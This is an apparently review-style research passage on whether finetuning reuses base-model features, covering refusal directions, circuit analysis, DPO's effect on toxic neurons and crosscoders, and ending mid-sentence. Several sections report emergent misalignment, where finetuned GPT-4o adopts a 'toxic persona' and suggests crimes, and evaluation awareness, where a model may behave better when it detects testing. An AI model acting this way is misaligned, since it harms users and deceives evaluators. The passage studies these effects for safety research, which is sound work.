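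The latents that respond to a request may not be the ones that prepare the reply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models may encode harmfulness as early as the last token of the user's message, and therefore treats separating "input-driven" latents from "output-driven" ones as an open task. Reading activations from the base and chat models just after the instruction, as Arditi and colleagues did, would mostly pick up recognition of harm. The end of the template is a better place to look for latents that prepare a refusal. On this interpretation, base and chat models share the recognition of harm but differ in how they reply.

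No way of prompting a base model is neutral enough to remove the problem. Experimenters can give it the chat template, but it may have seen the markers rarely or never, so its activations on them may mean little. They can write the request as a dialogue or use a URIAL-style prompt with example exchanges, but the examples then affect the activations too. They can also remove the template from the chat model's prompt, but that puts the chat model in an unfamiliar situation instead. It is sensible to try several of these and see which results hold up. Galichin and colleagues did this in their transfer measurements, changing the text and the model one at a time, but not in their case study on refusal. Reading the chat model at the bare newline as well would take little extra work. If its top latents there overlapped heavily with the base model's, most of the drift would be due to the template.

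### Base models that already refuse

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, though both papers assume they don't. *MLLMEraser* (2025) cites an earlier report that base models refuse some requests, and adds a case in which the Qwen2-VL-7B base model declined a sensitive request without any dedicated safety training. One case can't show how often this happens, and a base model could have learned to refuse from any conversations with assistants in its pretraining data. Still, the case shows that some path from harmful requests to refusals can exist before finetuning.

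In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest equivalent to the two-by-two test from the work on backtracking. They fitted refusal directions in base models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families and in their finetuned successors, and found that the directions differed. Steering the base model with the finetuned model's direction worked, but the base model's direction had only a limited effect in the finetuned model. The two-by-two test should give this pattern for a new trigger.

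A poor choice of prompt for the base model would produce the same pattern, since a direction fitted where the model isn't preparing an answer would be a poor refusal direction. Du and colleagues also tested a direction for whether a statement is true, which was very similar in the base and finetuned models and transferred well between them, so their method doesn't fail on base models in general. But the truthfulness prompts included four worked examples showing what kind of answer was expected, and the harmful requests had none.

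The toy model suggests why a base model can separate harmful from harmless requests along the refusal direction, and refuse when pushed along it, yet still not refuse most harmful requests. Let the refusal score be $1.5a - 2$ in both models, with $a = 0$ for harmless requests. For harmful requests, let $a = 1$ in the base model and $a = 3$ in the chat model. The base model's scores are then $-2$ for harmless requests and $-0.5$ for harmful ones, so the direction separates the two groups perfectly, but the model refuses neither. In the chat model, harmful requests score $2.5$. Steering the base model with $\alpha = 2$ raises its harmful requests to the same score. In this example, finetuning only strengthens an existing response.

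Arditi and colleagues' measurements count somewhat against this explanation, because the cosine similarities on harmful requests were about as high in the base models as in the chat models. If the activity does differ threefold, the difference must arise later in the prompt than the newline where they took these measurements.

### More than one refusal direction

The comparisons so far treat refusal as one thing. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 categories of request that a chat model should or often does decline, including requests that are harmful, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the assumption that it has a body. In Gemma 2 9B's chat model, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

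Steering with any of the directions had much the same effect on refusal rates, which rose together for harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Consistent with this, the researchers' SAE analysis found a core of latents common to many categories and others specific to a subject or style. Removal experiments also indicate that refusal has several parts, and that directions derived from a chat model matter more to its refusals than those derived from its base model.

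A similarity of about 0.5 between a base-model direction and a chat-model direction therefore doesn't show that finetuning replaced anything, since the directions for two kinds of refusal in a single chat model can be that far apart. Galichin and colleagues' steering result is also less surprising. Their rebuilt direction had a cosine of 0.51 with the original, and Joad and colleagues found that directions about that similar to one another can all induce refusals.

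Joad and colleagues studied only chat models, with SAEs trained on chat models, so their work doesn't show which parts of refusal already existed in the base model. Some parts may well have existed there and others not, since a base model learns what a crime is from ordinary text, but that text contains less about requests that exceed an AI model's abilities. Repeating the base-model tests separately for each category of refusal would show whether finetuning reused existing features for some categories and created new ones for others.

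### Misaligned personas in GPT-4o

In 2025, researchers found that finetuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. It is a good case for testing whether finetuning makes existing features active in new situations, because the model is trained on one narrow habit but its behaviour changes far more broadly.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reproduced the effect with bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 examples in each. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

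The researchers trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, then applied it to the chat model before and after the harmful finetuning. Using 44 questions that tend to reveal misalignment, they ranked the latents by how much their average activity had risen in the misaligned models. They steered the original chat model with each of the top 1,000 latents, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

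The "toxic persona" latent has the strongest effect. In pretraining documents, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it responds to prompts that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. Several of the other latents respond to sarcasm, including one that is active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

Steering the original GPT-4o by adding the toxic-persona direction made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Among the models the researchers compared on synthetic data, the rise in the toxic-persona latent's activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

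They suggest that training on bad advice turns up a villain feature the model already has from pretraining, when it learned to imitate many kinds of speaker, including villains and satirists. Training rewards anything that makes bad advice more likely, and turning up this feature would do that for all 6,000 examples at once. The feature also affects how the model talks about money, politics and human beings, so the model's behaviour would change there too.

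Of the behaviours here, this one provides the strongest evidence that finetuning can give an existing feature a new trigger. The dictionary is good evidence that the latents exist in the base model, and the pretraining documents give them a recognisable meaning. Their activity rose after finetuning. Steering with them also affected the model before the harmful training, so their connection to malicious answers is older than that training. But that earlier model was the chat version, so the latents' effect on the base model's output is an inference, though a natural one for features that are active on villains' speech.

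The usual doubt about steering applies, since the researchers pushed each latent nearly as hard as they could while keeping the output coherent. The rise in activity without steering partly eases that doubt. When they mixed good and bad training data, the toxic-persona latent became more active with only 5% bad examples, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This pattern fits a latent whose activity grows steadily and affects behaviour only above a threshold, but it also fits a latent that only accompanies the real cause.

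Not all misalignment seems to involve the toxic-persona latent. Models finetuned on human-written datasets, many of them harmless, also gave some misaligned answers, but these models were often incoherent and the latent was not very active in them.

The researchers took a model that had become misaligned after finetuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code and finetuned it again on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This suggests that the broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code are at least partly separate. The quick reversal fits the idea that the original finetuning had only made an existing feature more active, but doesn't prove it, because a small new mechanism might be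 just as quick to switch off.

### How old is "pre-existing"?

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Harmful finetuning amplified latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

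They also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection to try to trace the source of these latents. The search returned stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This is indirect evidence that the latents originate in pretraining. A more direct test would be to pretrain a model without such stories and check whether the latents still appear.

Researchers who choose directions by examining misaligned models may describe the result of the misalignment training instead of its cause. OpenAI fixed its dictionary in advance but chose ten latents from it afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this problem by extracting a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and by comparing interventions on them with interventions on random directions. These directions therefore predate the misalignment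 training, but only a test on the base model can show whether they date from pretraining.

The same ambiguity affects persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers and others described in 2025. These are directions for character traits, computed from a model's activations while it acts out a trait. According to *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), this work shows that finetuning can shape a model's character by pushing it along such directions, often unintentionally. Galichin and colleagues cite it as evidence that finetuning on personality data works through "pre-existing" vectors. But the researchers finetuned chat models and computed the vectors from chat models too. Their work therefore supports the claim that finetuning can make directions already in the chat model active in new situations, though the base model's role remains an assumption.

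### An assistant direction in base models

Lu and colleagues did examine base models. They asked three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected up to 1,200 responses for each role. They averaged the activations over each role's responses to get a vector for that role. They then subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the model's average activation when it answers as itself, and called the result the Assistant Axis.

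Pushing the chat models towards the assistant end made them give harmful answers less often when prompts asked them to adopt a bad character. Pushing them the other way made them more likely to adopt a role fully. For example, when Qwen was told to be an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

A related experiment avoided abnormal activations by setting a minimum for activity along the axis, roughly equal to its average during ordinary assistant answers, and raising the activity only when it fell below that minimum. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss of performance on the capability tests, although it required intervening at several layers at once. The axis therefore affects behaviour at values the model normally reaches, which nobody has shown for the unknown-entity latent in Gemma.

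To test whether the chat model's role directions existed before finetuning, researchers gave the Gemma base model responses that the chat model had written. The main directions along which the roles differ were almost identical in the two models.

That result is weaker evidence of inheritance than it seems, because both models processed the same text, in which a ghost speaks differently from a consultant. The researchers also compared the three chat models with one another and found that the first direction ordered the roles almost identically in each, with correlations above 0.92. Similar agreement between a base model and the chat model trained from it is therefore not specific evidence of inheritance. The lesser directions are more informative, since the third direction in Gemma had almost nothing in common with the third in Qwen or Llama. A match in the third direction between Gemma's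 base and chat models is harder to explain without inheritance.

The other test steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding the axis from their chat versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". These openings avoid the template problem because they are ordinary text that a base model can continue. With steering towards the assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The speakers also called themselves friendly, kind or helpful more often.

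So the direction exists in the base models and affects what they write, but there it favours helpful humans, not an AI assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly inherits these human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during finetuning. Finetuning therefore seems to have made the feature active in new situations, by making the helpful character the default, and also to have changed its meaning somewhat.

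One could test the first half of this by measuring where each model's answers to ordinary questions fall along the axis. The chat models' default answers lie at the extreme assistant end. If the base model's answers to the same questions were spread across the axis, finetuning would have changed which character appears when none is requested.

### Evaluation awareness from one checkpoint to the next

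Most of these comparisons use one checkpoint from before finetuning and one from after. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed a single feature through four checkpoints of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3: the base model, the model after imitation finetuning, the model after direct preference optimisation, and the final reasoning model.

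Evaluation awareness means that a model distinguishes a test from ordinary use, which matters because the model might behave better when tested. The researchers fitted a direction to 16 pairs of short prompts, in which the model is told that it is talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the direction separated real user prompts from questions in an honesty benchmark.

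At some layers, the direction already produced this separation in the base models. The separation improved after imitation finetuning and then stayed about the same. Nearly all of the change in the direction itself also came from imitation finetuning. Its cosine similarity between the base model and the finetuned checkpoints was only 0.72 for the smaller version and 0.83 for the larger, compared with at least 0.998 between any two of the three finetuned checkpoints.

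The researchers also had another language model judge how often each checkpoint's answers showed any sign of awareness of being tested:

| Checkpoint | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Imitation finetuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Steering towards the evaluation side made the models mention being tested more often, and this effect grew with each stage of training. New triggers alone don't easily explain this growth, because after imitation finetuning the direction hardly moved and separated the prompts about equally well. The later stages seem to have changed how the models use the direction. Another possibility is that reasoning models write out more of their thinking, which gives them more chances to mention a test.

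The direction is also a poor predictor of individual answers. Across the six finetuned models, the correlation between a prompt's score along the direction and the judge's score for the answer was at most 0.19, and for four of the models a random direction gave a higher correlation.

Heidari and colleagues looked for the feature in the base model and found a direction that separates the prompts, which most work on personas has not done. It is less certain what the direction represents. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that ordinary probes for evaluation awareness classified over 94% of real-use requests as tests when the requests were laid out like benchmark questions, and missed tests written in a casual style. Probes trained on pairs that separate a prompt's layout from its purpose followed the purpose.

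Heidari and colleagues' 16 pairs vary the stated purpose, but they tested the direction on benchmark questions and user messages, which also differ in layout. A base model could pass that test by recognising the layout of exam questions, which are common in its pretraining data. Testing the Olmo base models on casually written tests and on real requests laid out like benchmarks would show whether the models represent being evaluated at all.

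## Existing circuits made stronger or left unused

In the cases so far, finetuning gave a feature a new effect or a new trigger. It can also leave a whole circuit's function unchanged. The circuit may then perform that function better, which is the "stronger circuit" row of the toy model, or it may stay intact but rarely run because finetuning has removed whatever used to activate it. In both cases, behaviour can change a lot without the network learning a new kind of computation.

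### Keeping track of boxes

Training Llama-7B on arithmetic makes it better at tracking which object is in which box. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) investigates why. The prompts list seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and end with "Box F contains the", so the right next word is "apple". The base model got 66% of these right, compared with 14% for guessing. Two versions finetuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, got 82%. Vicuna-7B, finetuned on conversations, got 67%.

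To find the base model's circuit, the researchers used path patching. They ran the model on a prompt and on a scrambled version with a different question, labels and objects. They then replaced the signal along one path between two components with the signal from the scrambled run, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

$$\frac{p_{patched} - p_{original}}{p_{original}}$$

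If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the score is −0.25, and the path matters. They started from the output and worked backwards, first finding the attention heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that feed those. After they discarded heads that contributed almost nothing, 72 remained, in four groups:

- Structure readers work at the first mention of the box in question and appear to gather information about that part of the list.
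- Position detectors, at the box's label in the final question, work out where in the list the object is.
- Position transmitters carry this position to the last token.
- Value fetchers use the position to find the object and write its name into the output.

To test whether these heads pass along a position or the box's label, the researchers copied the output of chosen heads from one prompt into another. For example, the first prompt might list a book, a cup and a computer and ask about the computer's box, while the second lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the document's box. If the copied heads carry a position, the model should answer "cross", the third object in the second list. About 70% of the detector and transmitter heads carried positions by this test. The role of the structure readers is less certain because the researchers inferred it only from where those heads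 attend.

### Does the old circuit explain the new accuracy?

The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in the finetuned models. They replaced the output of every other attention head with its average and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the circuit alone}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

For Goat-7B, this is 0.73/0.82, or about 0.89.

| Model | Full model | The 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
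|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right, so these heads matter in all four models. But the faithfulness ratio makes the old circuit's share of the improvement look larger than it is. If arithmetic training had left the 72 heads only as good as before, their faithfulness in Goat-7B would still have been 0.66/0.82, or 0.80. On their own, the old heads improved by 7 points in Goat-7B and 6 in FLoat-7B, while each full model improved by 16. The rest of the gain depends on other heads. Vicuna's 0.97 is little evidence of how a circuit gets better, because Vicuna hardly improved.

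The circuit also covers only attention heads. The researchers left every MLP (the part of each layer that processes each token separately) in place, so some of the gain credited to the 72 heads may come from changes in the MLPs.

### Patching across models

Prakash and colleagues introduced patching across models to find which step had improved. They gave the base model and a finetuned model the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of some heads in the base model with those of the same heads in the finetuned model. If the base model's accuracy rises, finetuning improved something those heads carry. A coarser method joins the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other.

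Patching the position transmitters raised the base model's accuracy substantially, and patching the value fetchers raised it to the finetuned model's level. The researchers concluded that the finetuned models carry better information about the object's position and make better use of it.

The result for the value fetchers is less informative than it looks, because they are the last step and their output already contains the object the model is about to name. Any improvement earlier in the circuit would show up there, so patching them would restore the full accuracy almost regardless of which step had changed. The position transmitters are better evidence, because the base model's own value fetchers still have to turn the transmitters' output into an answer.

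The base model can use these patched outputs, which is good evidence for reuse. If the finetuned model had learned to track boxes differently, or to encode positions along different directions, the base model couldn't have used its outputs.

### The circuits with 175 heads

The same paper also contains evidence that finetuning does more than strengthen the original circuit. When the researchers searched for the circuit again in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, they found 175 heads in each, compared with 72 in the base model. The larger circuits roughly contain the original one, and the added heads have the same functions as the original heads. The researchers chose the heads for patching across models from these larger circuits, so heads outside the original 72 accounted for part of the improvement they transferred.

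The extra hundred or so heads were already in the base model, but they did little for this task before finetuning. Some may have carried a position signal too weak to pass the cut-off. Others may have done unrelated work until arithmetic training made them track positions, which would be a new mechanism in an existing component. Copying positions between prompts through these heads in the base model would help distinguish these two cases.

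The exact numbers also depend on the researchers' choice of cutoff. Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to include, and the researchers dropped those that contributed less than 1%. Modestly strengthening many weak heads could therefore make the circuit much larger.

### Same components, different connections

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected that such studies choose tasks the base model can already do. They instead chose five kinds of maths problem on which the small base model Pythia-1.4B got 16–40% right. Full finetuning raised this to 79–100%, and they compared the model's circuits at successive checkpoints during finetuning.

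Their method treats the network as a graph. The nodes are components such as attention heads, and an edge is the route by which one component's output reaches another's input. They estimated the importance of each edge as

$$\left| (e_{corr} - e_{clean})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L \right|$$

Here $e_{clean}$ is the signal on the edge for a normal problem and $e_{corr}$ is the signal for an altered one, such as one with plus changed to minus. The sum averages the gradient of the loss $L$ (how fast the loss changes as the signal changes) over $m = 5$ steps between the two. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the experimenter swapped one signal for the other. This approximation takes much less compute than patching every edge.

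Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of edges and counted the nodes and edges that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, relative to the size of the original circuit. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. The researchers concluded that finetuning mostly rearranges connections between components that were already involved.

Some of this difference comes from how changes are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. A head that swaps nine of its ten edges for nine others adds 18 edge changes and no node changes. The rate also sums the changes at every step, so an edge that drops out and later returns counts twice, even though the final circuit is the same.

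Wang and colleagues gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most and finetuned the model again. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they gave the same number of extra parameters to random layers. On addition and subtraction, the figures were 82.7% and 77.5%. These results make it more likely that the edge changes identify layers where training is useful, but they don't show whether training builds something new in those layers.

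Comparing circuits is also problematic when the base model is mostly wrong. The circuits reproduced most of the base model's behaviour, but much of that behaviour was wrong answers. A base circuit and a finetuned circuit that share many heads may both read the digits, while only the finetuned one calculates with them.

### Believing the prompt or believing memory

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (*Rewired or Gated?*, 2026) made a later comparison that covers chat models. They gave models a false statement, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and had them complete a sentence about his sport. A model can answer from the prompt or from its memory. Earlier work had found attention heads that favour the prompt, others that favour memory, and some that do both.

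The researchers ranked heads and edges by importance in three pairs of base and chat models, then compared the top of the two models' lists in each pair. They measured Jaccard overlap, which is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Two top-ten lists that share nine heads have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, and two that share eight have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

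| Model family | Follows the false statement, base → chat | Heads, top 10 | Edges, top 10 | Edges, top 50 | Edges, top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

They had decided in advance to compare the top 50 edges, and to call an overlap above 0.6 high and one below 0.3 low. By that rule, overlap is high for heads in all three families and for edges in Llama, while edges in Qwen and Gemma fall in between. But the table shows that these results depend heavily on how many heads or edges are compared. With the top ten edges, all three families would have high overlap, and with the top 1,000, none would. Even for heads, Qwen's overlap falls from 0.82 to 0.54 when the lists are extended from ten to twenty.

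### How much overlap to expect

Pandere and colleagues showed that these overlaps are far above chance, but chance is a weak baseline here, as it is for the intersection ratio. A better baseline is the overlap between two circuits in a single model, where finetuning can't cause any difference.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task that differ in things like sentence structure or subject matter. The average overlap between their top 5% of edges ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. Pandere and colleagues found edge overlaps within this range, 0.39–0.61, between base and chat models. Rewording a task can apparently change the list of top edges as much as finetuning does, although the two studies used very different cut-offs.

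Comparing circuits for different tasks weakens the case for reuse at the level of components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that in the Gemma 2 models, with the same family of edge-scoring methods, the component circuits for any two of the tasks tested had an overlap of 0.62 to 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and for working out who received something were identical. At the level of single neurons, the overlap was at most 0.19, except between two closely related sets of exam questions. A high overlap of heads before and after finetuning may therefore only mean that a few heads are important for almost everything. The comparison is rough, because these circuits covered the top 10% of components, a larger share than the top ten heads.

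The measured overlap between two circuits also depends on the method used to find them. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares three methods on the same models and prompts. The two gradient-based methods agreed with each other on edges about ten times as well as either did with the third, which removes edges one at a time. An overlap of 0.5 between a base model's circuit and a chat model's is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the method agrees with itself or with other methods.

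A more direct approach than comparing lists is to take a circuit found in one model and see whether it still works in another, as Prakash and colleagues did. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, did this for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in the prompt to pull an estimate towards it. They put a number from a slot machine before multiple-choice questions and looked in base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for the edges that carried its influence.

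Within each model, circuits found with low numbers also worked well for high numbers, and vice versa. Small circuits transferred less reliably between the base and chat versions, even though the important edges were in much the same layers. Most overlap studies lack a within-model baseline like this one. Here it suggests that finetuning changed which connections matter most, and did so more than a change of prompt does.

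### A circuit that is used less

An old circuit also fell partly out of use in the chat models that Pandere and colleagues tested. These models rejected false statements presented alone much more often than the base models did. But when the researchers expanded each statement into a short passage with made-up evidence, the chat models accepted it 88–99% of the time, almost as often as the base models. The chat models could still follow a false prompt, so finetuning must have changed when they do it.

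The researchers suppressed the five heads that most favoured the prompt. In the base models, this lowered the share of false statements the model followed by 31 percentage points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. The drops in the chat models were only 10, 12 and 34 points, but those models started from lower rates. Relative to the starting rate, the drop was 46% in the Llama base model and 38% in its chat version, 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 95% and 92% for Gemma. Suppressing random heads from the same half of the network had almost no effect. So when the chat model does follow the prompt, heads of this kind seem to matter nearly as much as they did before finetuning.

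It is less clear what made the chat models more sceptical. Pandere and colleagues attribute it to a slight reweighting of the heads towards memory. They scored each head from −1 (purely memory) to +1 (purely prompt), and the average score changed by between −0.046 and +0.003 in the three families. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain by themselves why the share of false statements that the models followed fell by 40 to 50 points. Earlier layers may have changed how strongly a bare statement activates the heads that favour the prompt. Copying these heads' outputs from the chat model into the base model would test whether the relevant change happens before or after them, but Pandere and colleagues leave such patching to future work.

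### Old abilities under a wrapper

The idea that finetuning covers up an ability without removing it appears earlier in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, by Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023). They worked with small models whose abilities they could control, compiling a known program directly into the weights of some and training others on strings produced by an artificial grammar.

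In one experiment, a model learned to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string. Jain and colleagues then finetuned it to count "b", on strings that always had exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could therefore succeed by counting "a" as before and adding one. They call a small addition like this to an existing ability a wrapper.

When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons from a model finetuned with a low learning rate, it largely went back to counting "a". A linear probe could still recover the number of "a"s from the finetuned model's activations. When they trained the model to count "a" again, it relearned the task after about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had originally learned to count only "b". In models that had seen more counting of "b" in pretraining, relearning took 100 to 1,000 steps.

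They found something similar in small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained models on stories that included plot twists, then finetuned them not to write twists. Two of the finetuned models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, as did a model that had never seen stories with twists. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the finetuned models did so in 44% and 56% of stories, compared with 31% for the other model. This suggests some of the original ability survived finetuning, although the gap had mostly closed after 3,000 steps.

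The counting experiment was set up so that a wrapper would be the easiest solution. Finetuning did change the compiled model's attention patterns when the fixed difference between "a" and "b" was removed and the learning rate was higher. The experiments show that finetuning can hide an ability behind a small addition, but they don't show that it usually does so in a large model trained on varied data.

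### What preference training does to toxic neurons

Lee, Bai and colleagues looked for a hidden ability of this kind in a real language model, GPT-2 medium, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained it with direct preference optimisation on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, stopping when the loss on held-out pairs levelled off. The model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke abuse fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

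They traced the toxicity to neurons in the MLPs. A neuron $i$ compares the incoming activation $x$ with its input weights $k_i$, and adds a fixed vector $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to the result:

$$m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = m_i\, v_i$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps $m_i$ close to zero when $k_i \cdot x$ is negative. The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic text and selected the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ best matched the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promote insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them at the last layer lowered the toxicity score to 0.305, so such vectors can affect what the model writes.

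Preference training hardly changed these neurons' weights, and the similarity of all the model's weights before and after was above 0.99. But the toxic neurons were less active on the same prompts, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a shift in the residual stream. If $k_i \cdot x$ was 2 before training, for example, and the shift contributes −2.5, the neuron becomes almost inactive even though its own weights are the same. In the notation of the toy model, the activity $a$ has fallen while the readout $w$ has stayed the same. Lee and colleagues could also undo the effect of the training with a small change to the weights, as one would expect if the toxic neurons still worked.

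The change was located in a handful of neurons in Jain and colleagues' models but spread over many layers in GPT-2. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because preference training, unlike ordinary finetuning, penalises a model for moving too far from the original. Many small changes may avoid the penalty better than one large local change. A straightforward test would be to run the same preference training with and without the penalty.

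### How much of the effect the toxic neurons explain

The toxic neurons are still there and less active after preference training, but this doesn't show that their lower activity made the model less toxic. Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested this in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), using GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They took each model before preference training and set its 256 most toxic neurons to the average activity those neurons had after training. If the lower activity were responsible, this alone should have reduced toxicity about as much as the training did.

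Intervening on the toxic neurons lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, whereas preference training lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore explain 0.080 of the 0.335 drop, or 24%. The share was 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

According to Yang and colleagues, preference training reduces toxicity mostly through small changes in activity across all the MLP neurons. Some neurons that write in the toxic direction become less active, and some that write in the opposite direction become more active. Lee and colleagues had considered only toxic neurons with positive activity. Yang and colleagues also included toxic neurons with negative activity, and neurons with positive or negative activity that write against toxicity. Patching all four groups together reduced toxicity more than preference training did in GPT-2 and Mistral, about 94% as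 much in Gemma and about 85% as much in Llama.

The four groups explain less than their small number might suggest, because together they contain every MLP neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, which is more than half of the MLP neurons in each model. Patching them can have a larger effect than the training itself, probably because it leaves out the neurons whose contribution rose. The result shows that the change is widespread, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that could be compared with a circuit in the base model.

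Lee and colleagues' other finding has held up better. In all four models, preference training barely changed the vectors that the MLP neurons write, including those of the toxic neurons.

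## How new features are looked for, and what has been found

Most experiments so far have started with something in the base model, such as a latent, a direction or a set of attention heads, and examined what happened to it after finetuning. This approach works well for finding reuse but can easily miss features that are new.

Two points best support the opposing view, that finetuning adds features. First, the successful transfer of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from the base model to the chat model can't rule out new directions, because the SAE can reconstruct a new direction from old latents or miss it altogether. Second, a chat model has to handle things that are rare in pretraining text, such as markers that separate its turns from the user's, and questions about its own feelings.

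*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports a result that fits this view. The researchers searched a base SAE for latents specific to the Gemma 2 2B chat model and could not interpret the ones they found. When they ran the same search in an SAE trained on the chat model, they found many interpretable latents. But they note that the base SAE may have been too small or too little trained, and OpenAI's researchers found interpretable latents with a base SAE when they studied misaligned versions of GPT-4o.

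### One dictionary for two models

In a forum discussion about transferring base SAEs, one participant argued that a single SAE can't show that finetuning created or destroyed a feature. If a base-model latent is never active in the chat model, finetuning may have removed the feature, or the chat model may represent it along a different direction. The same doubt applies to a latent from a chat-model SAE that is never active in the base model. The participant suggested training one SAE on each model and matching latents that are active on the same texts. This method would reveal a new feature only if the base SAE had found every feature in the base model, which the participant called a strong assumption.

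*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a study of how features develop during pretraining, notes that separately trained SAEs have separate dictionaries, which researchers can't compare directly. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues address this problem in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by finetuning the base model's SAE and seeing which latents change. Another remedy is to train one dictionary on both models from the start.

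Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes one activity $f_j$ for each latent from the two models' activations together:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{base} \cdot x_{base} + e_j^{chat} \cdot x_{chat} + b_j\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent then has two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

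$$\hat{x}_{base} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{base} + b^{base}, \qquad \hat{x}_{chat} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{chat} + b^{chat}$$

A single crosscoder latent can have a different direction in each model, so it can still represent a feature whose direction changes during finetuning, as long as the same inputs activate it. This answers the part of the forum objection about moved directions. Like any dictionary, the crosscoder may still miss features.

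A latent that helps to rebuild only the chat model needs no base direction, so training should shrink that direction towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this by comparing the two lengths:

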